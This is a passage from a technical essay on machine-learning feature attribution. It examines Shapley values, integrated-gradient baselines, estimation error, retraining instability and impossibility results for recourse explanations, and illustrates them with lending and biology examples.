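The second experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, probably because a Lasso model tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest, sometimes including one that affects the simulated response. Conditional values give some credit back to the dropped genes, which is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next.

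Chen and colleagues got about the same benefit more easily by training an Elastic Net, a related regression that spreads its weights over similar features, and explaining it with interventional values. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop. It may therefore be better to change the model than the explanation if the aim is to learn about the world.

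Conditional values may also help find proxies, which are permitted features that stand in for a forbidden one. Chen and colleagues used a linear model and health-survey data on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model didn't use body mass index, but when they included it among the features to explain, it received conditional credit because it is correlated with waist circumference and other features that the model uses. An auditor could look for proxies for race or sex in the same way. Such credit shows that a feature carries information about the output, but not that the model's designers or the training process exploited it. Chen and colleagues concede that a plain correlation analysis can also find proxies.

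The field has not settled on one convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard, while Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg call interventional values more widely used. TreeSHAP, a popular program for models made of decision trees, offers both. A reader who sees "SHAP values" in a paper or an audit therefore still has to find out which value function was used.

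### Compared with whom?

The interventional value function does not specify where the replacement values come from. In Merrick and Taly's moving company example, the model hires only men, but being male gets an attribution of only 0.10 because the comparison group is 90% male and its average score is already 0.9. When the replacement values are drawn uniformly from all possible inputs, being male gets 0.50.

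Shapley values can be computed against a single reference input, such as one particular other applicant, whose features serve as the replacements. Merrick and Taly proved that averaging these values over the whole comparison group gives the interventional values for that group. Each attribution therefore explains an output by contrast with the group's outputs, so the user should choose the group deliberately. If a program grades an essay B+, the student probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, not with all essays.

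The choice of comparison group changed the explanation of why a loan model rejected a borrower with a high income. The model accepted only 15% of applications, so comparing the borrower with all applicants mostly meant comparing them with other rejected people. Credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each received an attribution of 0.00 in that comparison, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 against accepted applicants. Recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. The differences are modest, but a borrower who saw only the comparison with all applicants would conclude that three relevant features had played no part.

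Drawing the replacements evenly from all possible values worked well for the movers, but it can go badly wrong elsewhere. In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, it gave almost all the credit to capital gains. More than 90% of people in the data, including the person in question, have no capital gains, but a number drawn evenly from the possible range is almost never zero. The attribution therefore compared this person with an unrealistic population in which almost everyone has capital gains.

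An average over a sensible group of references can also mislead. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, the time of day had an average attribution of just 3, although it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with single references. Its attributions were positive against some references and negative against others, so they nearly cancelled. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of attributions before trusting the average, or grouping references that give similar results. Kumar and colleagues add that the average output may not be a natural point of comparison, since there may be no input that produces it.

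### Baselines for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients raise the same issue in a simpler form. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises and then stays flat. At the input x = 2, the attribution is 1 with baseline 0, as calculated earlier, and 2 with baseline −1. With baseline 1, it is 0, because the function is flat between 1 and 2. The slope at the input is 0 in all three cases.

These numbers are all correct, because with a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(2) − f(b), the difference between the output and the baseline output. That difference is worth knowing if the baseline is a meaningful alternative, such as no dose of a drug or last month's reading. If the user wants to know what a slightly larger or smaller x would do, the slope shows this directly without a baseline.

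A feature that equals its baseline always gets zero attribution, however the model uses it. The integrated gradients formula multiplies the average slope by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is then 0. Shapley values with a single reference also give the feature zero, because switching it from its baseline value to its input value changes nothing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a patient with a blood sugar of zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high risk the model predicts. Similarly, a black baseline gives zero to every black pixel, even when those pixels form the object in the picture, such as a blackbird.

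Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that when a lender explains a rejection, the baseline should share the applicant's age and anything else they can't change. Those features then get zero, and the whole difference in the model's output between the applicant and the baseline goes to features the applicant can change. The zero for age comes from the choice of baseline and doesn't mean that the model ignores age.

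For images, Sturmfels and colleagues went through several alternatives to black:

- The picture that differs as much as possible from the input, pixel by pixel. No pixel equals its baseline, but the baseline contains a great deal of information about the input, so it hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy of the input. This favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes smooth areas.
- Random noise. Some pixels will match the input by accident, so one has to average over many draws, and the noise treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated.
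- Other pictures from the training data, again averaged over many draws. This avoids a fixed blind spot for one colour but takes more computation.

They compared these baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and recording how much the network's score for the correct class fell. Training pictures and uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. In another test, which removed a whole box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about the same and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because most photographs have their subject in the middle.

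Sturmfels and colleagues did not conclude which baseline is best, and a test of this kind seems unable to show it. To remove a pixel, the tester must replace it with something, and the test is supposed to settle what that replacement should be. Removing a word from a language model's prompt poses the same problem. A user with a specific comparison in mind is in a better position, because the comparison determines the baseline.

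### Which path to take

Even with a fixed baseline, there are many paths from it to the input. For the product x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path that changes x₁ and then x₂ attributes the whole change in output to x₂, because changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. The opposite order attributes it all to x₁, and the straight line attributes 1/2 to each feature.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued for the straight line by claiming that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other basic axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. They based the first claim on a theorem about sharing costs. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. In the cost-sharing problem, more demand never lowers the total cost,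 and nobody's share can be negative. But a neural network's output can fall when an input increases, so negative attributions have to be possible.

That allows some strange methods. The theorem is about monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. A non-monotone path for x₁x₂ could go once around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to the start, and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Along this path, x₂ rises twice while x₁ is 1, which gives x₂ an attribution of 2, and x₁ falls once while x₂ is 1, which gives x₁ an attribution of −1. All the other moves take place while the other feature is 0, so they don't change the output. The attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the path also satisfies the other three axioms. But x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output between the baseline and the input. No average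 of monotone paths could produce that result, so the claim is false as Lundstrom and colleagues interpret it.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired it by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Roughly, if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input, no feature may get a negative attribution. With this axiom, every method that satisfies the list averages over monotone paths. The axiom seems reasonable, but it still doesn't single out the straight line. Shapley values with a single reference also average over monotone paths, those that switch one feature at a time. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite others who found further single paths that satisfy all the original axioms, including symmetry, and are easy to compute, though less simple than a straight line.

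The choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values then depends on more specific properties. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients give 180 and 36, the same 5-to-1 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. If the model depends only on the sum of the two features, as when two farms deliver the same grain to one mill, shares in proportion to the amounts seem fair. Integrated gradients also have an advantage for photographs, because the points on their straight line from a black baseline are darker versions of the picture, while Shapley values switch pixels one at a time and produce a patchwork of picture and black. Switching makes more sense for features that are either present or absent, because the points in between have no meaning. It is also the only option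 of the two for models built from decision trees, which have no useful slopes.

Some researchers have replaced the straight path from baseline to input to get cleaner attribution maps. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model, bringing in the least important pixels first, and in its examples less of the attribution falls outside the object. A cleaner map is easier to look at, but it does not necessarily reflect what the network does more accurately.

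### Completeness against local behaviour

No choice of baseline or path makes a complete attribution describe local behaviour the way a slope does. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), Srinivas and Fleuret call an attribution weakly dependent on the input if it stays the same throughout such a region. One would want this from a description of how the model works there, since the weights stay the same too. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no attribution method with one number per feature can have both this property and completeness in general.

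If attributions must add up to the output, they can change even where the model is the same straight line. For f(x) = 3x and baseline 0, the attribution must be 3 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2. The gradient is 3 at both points, so it cannot equal the output at both. Srinivas and Fleuret's result goes further because their notion of completeness only requires that the output can be recovered from the attributions and the input together. Even this weaker requirement fails, because a linear model with n features has n weights and a constant, and n attributions cannot in general capture all n + 1 numbers. For example, 3x and 3x + 5 have the same gradient everywhere but never the same output.

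Completeness is also a problem for anyone interested in local behaviour. Near x = 2, the function that rises and then stays flat is identical to a function that is 1 everywhere, yet integrated gradients with baseline 0 give the first an attribution of 1 and the second an attribution of 0. The difference comes entirely from the first function's rise between x = 0 and x = 1, which may be far outside the range of changes the user has in mind.

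Srinivas and Fleuret's solution, full-gradients, keeps both properties by assigning attributions to the constants inside the network as well as to the features. A large network has a constant for every neuron, so the explanation is no longer a short list with one number per feature.

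## Separating sampling error from the limits of the exact values

Once an analyst chooses a value function or baseline, each attribution has an exact value, which most programs only estimate. If one feature gets 0.31 and another 0.28, their order might change if the program runs again with different random draws. It might also change if someone retrains the model on the same data, even if the program computes the values exactly.

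Programs estimate Shapley values because computing them exactly takes too many runs of the model. The formula uses v(S) for every subset S of the features, and 20 features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. If v averages over 100 rows of data, explaining a single input takes about 105 million runs.

### Sampling orders of the features

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of them. The program draws an order, starts from v of the empty set, adds the features one at a time and records how much v changes at each step. It repeats this with new orders and averages the changes for each feature. Each order takes n + 1 evaluations of v and yields one observation per feature. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) proves that this kind of estimate is right on average, converges to the exact value, and has errors that follow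 a bell curve when many orders are sampled.

For the product x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), whichever feature comes second in an order gets the whole 1, so the estimate for x₁ is the share of sampled orders in which x₁ comes second. The standard deviation of this estimate is 1/(2√m) for m orders, which is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000. As with any average of independent draws, a hundred times as many samples make the error about ten times smaller.

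Running each order backwards as well can save a lot of this work. In the product, an order and its reverse give x₁ contributions of 0 and 1, which average to exactly 1/2. Averaging each order with its reverse removes all the sampling error whenever features interact only in pairs, because reversing the order swaps which feature in each pair comes second.

Checking completeness can't detect sampling error here, because completeness holds within every order, even a single order in which x₁ gets no credit and x₂ gets all of it.

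### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP gets at the same values through a regression. It looks for numbers φ₁ to φₙ such that, for every set S, the numbers of its members add up to roughly v(S) − v(∅). The exact Shapley values minimise

Σ w(|S|) × [ Σᵢ∈S φᵢ − (v(S) − v(∅)) ]², with w(s) = 1 / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. The outer sum leaves out the empty and the full set, and the φᵢ have to add up to the full difference in output. With two features, only the sets {1} and {2} remain, and they have equal weights. Suppose x₁ alone raises the output by a, x₂ alone by b, and both together by t. The best fit would be a and b if these added up to t. Since they generally don't, the regression splits the shortfall t − a − b equally, which gives φ₁ = a/2 + (t − b)/2, the Shapley value of x₁.

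The full regression still needs v for every set, so KernelSHAP draws sets at random, with probabilities proportional to w, and solves the regression on only those sets. Each evaluation of v helps estimate all n Shapley values. With 20 features, sets of size one get about five times as many draws in total as sets of size ten.

If the model has no interactions, the regression fits perfectly, and *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the sampled estimate is exact once the drawn sets are varied enough to determine the values. Interactions cause the sampling error, and they also make the exact values ambiguous.

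Despite KernelSHAP's popularity, nobody had proved a bound on its error after a given number of draws. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, proved one for a modified version, Leverage SHAP. It draws sets according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each set's row matters to the regression. This amounts to picking a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then a random set of that size. For a fixed chance of failure, on the order of n log n + n/ε evaluations bring the squared error of the fit within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. The squared error of the attributions is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared exact values, where γ measures how poorly the best additive fit matches v.

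Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, then proved the first such guarantee for KernelSHAP itself. Under this guarantee, halving the permitted error requires four times as many draws, as it does for sampled orders. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean squared error of each of the main estimators is approximately a variance divided by the number of draws, once that number exceeds n times some power of log n. The methods therefore differ mainly in the variance. Liu and colleagues reduce it by fitting a simple function whose Shapley values are easy to compute, then sampling only what that function misses.

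Musco and Witter measured the methods' errors on tree models, for which they could compute the exact values. On the Communities dataset, with ten evaluations per feature, plain KernelSHAP had a median error of about 30% of the length of the vector of exact values. The error was 13% for the optimised version in the SHAP library, which pairs each set with its complement and avoids repeats, and 10% for Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP was best or tied for best throughout their tests, but Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that no sampling scheme was always best.

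A user can't calculate how many draws to make directly from these bounds, because they contain quantities like γ that depend on the unknown values of v. The bounds also limit the error of the list as a whole, so two features with similar values can still come out in the wrong order. Running the program several times on the same model with different random seeds is a more direct way to check whether an order is reliable. If the background rows are a random sample, they need to change between runs too.

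### Steps along the integrated-gradients line

Integrated gradients have no sets to enumerate. The program replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + (k/m)(x − b) ), for k = 1 to m

Each point takes one gradient computation, which gives the slopes for all features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

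Here completeness does provide a check. The exact attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), but nothing forces the approximate ones to do so, and a gap means that there are too few steps. Take the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, with baseline 0 and input 2, where the exact attribution is 1. Five steps give 0.8, 25 steps give 0.96 and 125 steps give 0.992. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of steps, faster than with random sampling. (If the baseline is a distribution and the program samples from it, the slower rate applies to that part.)

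A gap of zero is weaker evidence, because errors can cancel. Let g be that function and let the model be g(x₁) − g(x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). The exact attributions are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Each is off by 0.2, but they add up to 0, which is the change in output. Doubling the number of steps is therefore a useful check on whether the individual attributions change.

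### When exact Shapley values are feasible

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for models made of decision trees without sampling. A tree of depth four tests at most four features on the way to any leaf, however many features the dataset has. When a model adds up the outputs of many trees, TreeSHAP can also add up their Shapley values, because Shapley values are additive.

Whether exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently depends on the model and the value function. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventional and single-baseline values take only polynomial time for decision trees, sums of trees and linear models. Conditional values are NP-hard to compute for the same models when the distribution is given by a dataset. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can compute them exactly, so TreeSHAP's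 fast conditional option must in general be an approximation. Even single-baseline values are hard to compute for neural networks and for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote.

A proof in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) shows why exact SHAP values can be hard to compute. Suppose a model takes n features that are each 0 or 1, with all inputs equally likely, and returns 0 or 1. By completeness, the output at x minus the sum of the SHAP values is the average output. Multiplying this average by 2ⁿ gives the number of inputs on which the model returns 1. For a logical "and" of two features, the SHAP values at (1, 1) are 3/8 each, and 2² × (1 − 3/4) = 1, which is correct. A fast method for computing exact SHAP values could therefore also quickly count the solutions of a logical formula, which is at least as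 hard as any problem in NP.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that exact SHAP values can be intractable to compute even for a model as simple as logistic regression with independent features. This result applies when the values explain the model's predicted probability. The log odds of the same model are linear, so their SHAP values are easy to compute.

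These worst-case results apply to exact answers, and sampling avoids them by accepting a small absolute error. But Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a bound on the *relative* error is also NP-hard. A method with such a guarantee would have to distinguish a tiny value from zero, which sampling can't do in general.

### Training the model again

All of this concerns one fixed model. Another training run may produce a model that is just as accurate but relies on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe it as common in real prediction tasks. If two columns carry nearly the same information, chance can determine which one a model uses more.

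*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turns this into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with each model's attributions, stable if it stays the same across retrained models, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. (Completeness here does not mean that attributions add up.) No ranking can have all three properties if training can produce one model that relies more on feature j and another that relies more on feature k, because a stable and complete ranking must rank the same one higher for both models, which contradicts one of them.

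The proof needs no further axioms, and the proof checker Lean confirms it, but the result depends almost entirely on the supposition. Caraker and colleagues argue that the supposition holds for correlated features if the data and the training procedure treat them symmetrically, although they concede that one step in this argument is informal. Correlation alone is not enough. In their test on Lending Club loans, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but no pair changed order, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

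Their numerical predictions do rest on added axioms about how often boosted trees split on each feature and how attributions depend on those splits. These axioms imply that, for two features with correlation ρ, the leading feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Lean can verify that the formula follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real training.

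The experiments are better evidence that the problem is real. For one of them, Caraker and colleagues used a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and counted a pair as unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of cases:

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
| --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP's background sample of 50 rows, with one fixed neural network | 11% |
| KernelSHAP's background sample of 200 rows, with one fixed neural network | 4% |
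| The neural network, trained 20 times | 87% |

Better estimates reduced the first kind of variation, but they could not have removed much of the variation between networks.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each, and found instability in 52 of them (68%). They counted a dataset as unstable if the less common order of at least one pair of correlated features occurred in more than 10% of the models. Datasets with many pairs can easily meet this criterion, and the instability rate was 93% for datasets with 20 or more features but 35% for the rest. Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that.

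They call the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch many borderline pairs. But false alarms also accumulate across pairs. By their figures, a pair with a true rate of only 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so if 20 such pairs were independent, at least one would cross it 79% of the time.

Their remedy, DASH, averages the importance scores over about 25 retrained models. Averaging 25 independent scores cuts the variance to a 25th, so clear differences become stable, while interchangeable features end up nearly tied. The proof that they tie exactly uses the added axioms. In one comparison on synthetic data, DASH reduced changes of order from 16–19% to 3–4%. It helped much less with two size measurements in the breast-cancer data that have a correlation of 0.98. Their order changed 45% of the time with single models and still 30% with averages over 25.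 Caraker and colleagues' formula suggests using about 120 models for this pair.

Whether to average attributions across models depends on the question. A biologist looking for relevant genes should worry if the ranking changes with the random seed. A rejected loan applicant, though, wants to know about the model that made the decision, and an average over 25 models may misdescribe it. In Caraker and colleagues' simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applications, the top reason for rejection differed among the 25 models in 43% of cases. Each of those reasons can still correctly reflect the attributions for its own model.

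### What more samples cannot fix

More draws or training runs can't answer a question that the exact values leave open. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a model that uses a feature whose SHAP value is exactly 0 on all the data. Similarly, even perfect estimates at (1, 1) don't reveal c in the earlier family of functions c(x₁ + x₂) + (1 − 2c)x₁x₂, although a program that samples orders computes c along the way. When x₂ comes first, the program runs the model on (0, 1), gets the output c, and credits c to x₂ and 1 − c to x₁. When x₁ comes first, the credits are reversed, so the average is 1/2 each. A user would need the output at (0, 1) to predict the effect of setting x₁ to 0, but the averaging removes it.

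## Predicting what happens when a feature is changed

An attribution can leave the effect of a change open even when the model has no interactions and the program computes every value exactly. Take a model with a single feature t, an input of t = 1 and a baseline of t = 0. Completeness forces the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), so it depends on the output at those two points and nowhere else. These three models all return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

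| Model | Attribution at t = 1 | Slope at t = 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3t − 2t² | 1 | −1 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| min(1, 2t) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The curve 3t − 2t² rises to 1.125 at t = 3/4 and then falls. Its slope, 3 − 4t, goes from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input and averages 1, so integrated gradients give it the same attribution as the straight line. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the difference in output between the baseline and the input, which is also 1.

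Suppose t is an applicant's savings, the output is a credit score, and the applicant is at t = 1 with a baseline of 0. Saving a little more would raise the score if the model is t, lower it if the model is 3t − 2t², and leave it unchanged if the model is min(1, 2t). The output and the attribution are both 1 in all three cases, so an adviser who sees only those has to give the same advice. More generally, for the model t + kt(1 − t), the attribution at t = 1 is 1 whatever k is, but the slope there is 1 − k, which can be any number.

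### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. A user wants to test a hypothesis about what the output does when feature j moves by up to δ and the other features stay fixed. The user sees the attributions from a complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP with the interventional value function, and may apply any rule to them. If the model class is rich enough, every such rule satisfies

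specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both rates are the worst over the class. Random guessing already achieves equality, so the attributions don't improve on it.

A class of models is "rich enough" if a model's behaviour within the range around x puts no limit on its behaviour elsewhere, so that for every model, the class also contains others that match it within the range but behave quite differently outside it. Linear models fail this condition because their slope in one place determines their slope everywhere. Neural networks meet it easily. The argument also needs at least part of the baseline to lie outside the range, because that is where it changes the model's behaviour.

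The proof goes as follows.

1. Choose a model that satisfies the null hypothesis and depends on feature j alone, so that f(x) = g(xⱼ).
2. Linearity and completeness fix the attribution of feature j at g(xⱼ) minus the average of g over the baseline. Every other feature gets 0.
3. Keep g as it is within the range and bend it outside. The output g(xⱼ) stays the same but the baseline average moves, and with enough bending the attribution reaches any chosen number c.
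4. Do the same to a model that satisfies the alternative hypothesis, with the same c. The two models now have identical attributions for every feature.
5. Any rule must therefore reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so they add up to at most 1.

A simple function can bend this way, for example t + 8 × max(0, 3/4 − t). From t = 3/4 upwards, the second term is zero, so the function equals t and has a slope of 1. At the baseline t = 0, it returns 6. The attribution at t = 1 is therefore 1 − 6 = −5, although the function still equals t near the input. Replacing the 8 with a suitable number gives any other attribution. A single ReLU neuron, the standard building block of many networks, can compute max(0, 3/4 − t). The same argument applies if the baseline is a distribution and only a tenth of it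 lies outside the range, but the function then has to change ten times as much there.

Bilodeau and colleagues draw corollaries for recourse and for spurious features. For recourse, consider the models t and 3t − 2t². Increasing t gives an applicant a better result than decreasing it under the first model but not the second, so no rule based on the models' attributions can advise both applicants correctly. For spurious features, suppose t is a setting on the X-ray machine that should not affect a diagnosis. Small changes around t = 1 affect the output of the model t but not that of min(1, 2t).

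The bending argument doesn't apply to a watermark that is either present or absent if the baseline is an X-ray without the watermark, because the range then has to include the baseline. But interactions cause the same failure. The earlier "and" and "or" models have equal attributions, yet removing x₁ changes the output of only one of them.

An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative attribution from the lender's term 3 × income, even though earning more would raise the score. Dividing the attribution by the difference between the applicant's income and the baseline gives the correct weight of 3. For a model of one feature, this quotient is the average slope between the baseline and the input, which is 1 for all three curves in the table, so it doesn't distinguish them. The theorem applies to this correction and to more sophisticated ones because it covers every rule that takes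 the attributions as its input.

### What the plain gradient can do

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it distinguishes the three curves. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can support correct conclusions about recourse over a small enough range. If the slope at x is positive, then within some range around x, increasing the feature raises the output and decreasing it lowers the output.

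How small that range has to be depends on the model, which the user doesn't know. Take the function −t + 0.02 × sin(100(t − 1)), a falling line with a fine ripple on it. Its slope at t = 1 is −1 + 2 = 1, so the gradient suggests that increasing t will raise the output. It does, but only for about the first hundredth of a unit. If an applicant increases t by half a unit, the output falls by about 0.5. If the user fixes the range in advance and the class contains functions like this one, the gradient does no better than guessing either.

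Günther and colleagues proved a related result for the case where the model can be any differentiable function that stays within a given distance of some line. The model's gradient at x then does not rule out any pattern of predictions on a finite random sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative once the user knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope is s and can change by at most β per unit, it keeps its sign for a distance of at least |s|/β. For 3t − 2t², the slope at t = 1 is −1 and changes by 4 per unit, so it stays negative down to t = 3/4, where the curve peaks.

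The gradient is a better starting point than a complete attribution for questions about small changes to a smooth model. It doesn't help with a model made of decision trees, because the output changes in steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The effect of changing a feature in such a model depends on where the next steps are and whether they go up or down.

### How often the sign misleads

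The theorem concerns the worst case, so one model in the class is enough to break a rule's guarantee, even if the rule works well on the models that people train. An attribution may still give the right answer for a particular model, but the user cannot tell from the attributions alone whether it does.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for simple polynomials. Assuming the baseline has a mean of 0, they show that the sign of the attribution is misleading between 25% and 50% of the time. A coin flip would be misleading 50% of the time, so at the lower end of that range the sign is better than chance, though probably not reliable enough to base financial advice on.

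I would not carry those percentages over to other settings, because they depend heavily on the details.

 

The function at + bt² has a slope of a + 2b at the input t = 1. In this example, a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean 0. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is a + b, and its sign differs from the slope's about 10% of the time. With a baseline that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, which also has a mean of 0, the attribution is a, and its sign differs from the slope's about 35% of the time.

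Tests on real models are also useful, because real models are neither random polynomials nor worst cases. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) checked whether changing those features would get anyone approved. They trained models on three public lending datasets, with the features divided into discrete values, and computed every outcome that each rejected applicant could reach by acting on one feature. Then they looked at SHAP's top four features. The percentages below are shares of all rejected applicants.

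| Dataset and model | Could win approval through one feature | SHAP's top four include such a feature | The same, leaving out features nobody can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| FICO, boosted trees | 25.3% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.9% | 32.7% |
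| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Give Me Credit, boosted trees | 76.0% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

The first column of percentages is needed to interpret the others. Cheon and colleagues report that 77.3% of SHAP explanations for the FICO logistic regression contained no feature that would help, but no list of single features could have helped 59% of those applicants. Some needed to change several features at once, and 22.2% would have been rejected whatever they did.

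The German figures are so low largely because applicants can change only 9 of the 36 features. When the lists leave out the other 27, they include a useful feature for nearly half of the applicants who have one. On the other two datasets, the filtered lists include one for roughly 70% to 90% of such applicants. That is a fairly good result for SHAP, but allowing four features per list makes the test lenient, and the applicant still doesn't know which of the four to act on. At most 22.8% of the filtered lists contained only features that would work, partly because many applicants had fewer than four such features.

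These failures also have a different cause from the one in the theorem, at least for logistic regression. They happen because the feature can't change, or can't change enough to cross the threshold for approval. The output of a logistic regression never switches between rising and falling as a feature increases, so a user who knows the baseline can recover the right direction from the attribution.

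Boosted trees behave more like the bent curves in the theorem. In a second experiment, Cheon and colleagues kept the continuous features of the Give Me Credit data as they were and sampled 500 reachable values per feature for each of 23,459 rejected applicants. SHAP highlighted monthly income in 48.1% of its explanations, and changing income could win approval in 20.6% of those. But in 10.7% of cases, the applicant had to earn *less*. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 would have been approved only if that income fell by at least 581. Another, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%, and approval became possible again only below about 50%.

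So a standard training procedure on ordinary data produces models whose predictions reverse direction within a range that applicants care about. The experiment doesn't establish how common this is in neural networks or in the models lenders use, some of which are built so that more income can never hurt an applicant. If a user knows that a model has this constraint, the possible models no longer form the rich class that the theorem assumes.

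### The comparison with the baseline

A defender of Shapley values could reply that an attribution is meant to compare the model's output for an input with a baseline output, not to give the model's slope at that input. For a model with one feature, the attribution exactly equals the difference between the two outputs. The theorem does not contradict this interpretation.

The reply is correct, but interactions between features limit how far it applies. In the "and" model, returning x₁ to its baseline value lowers the output from 1 to 0, yet its attribution is 1/2. An attribution gives the exact effect of returning one feature to its baseline, with the others unchanged, only if the model has no interactions or the other features already have their baseline values.

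A feature's Shapley value can also change sign when the comparison population changes. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x₂² is 13, and the Shapley value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is 12. The slope in x₂ is −8 in both cases, so lowering x₂ a little would raise the model's output for this person. The value of 12 correctly reflects that this person's x₂² is below average, but it would be a mistake to read it as a reason to raise x₂.

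A user who cares about small changes can choose a baseline close to the input. With a baseline of t = 0.9, the three curves get attributions of 0.1, −0.08 and 0, which have the same signs as their slopes. If the range extends to 0.9, the theorem no longer applies, because the whole baseline lies inside the range. But the attribution is then just the difference between two model outputs, which the user could get by running the model twice.

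### Recourse and robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that even an attribution designed purely for recourse, with full knowledge of the model and no completeness requirement, cannot always be robust. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get what they want by moving at most a distance δ from their input x, the list of numbers points from x towards some input that achieves this. Only the direction of the list matters, and any direction that works will do. They call an attribution robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the input never makes it jump.

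The theorem is that, for a wide range of goals that depend only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. Each property is easy to achieve alone. A counterfactual explanation, which finds the nearest input with a good enough outcome, is always recourse sensitive, and an attribution of zero everywhere is robust.

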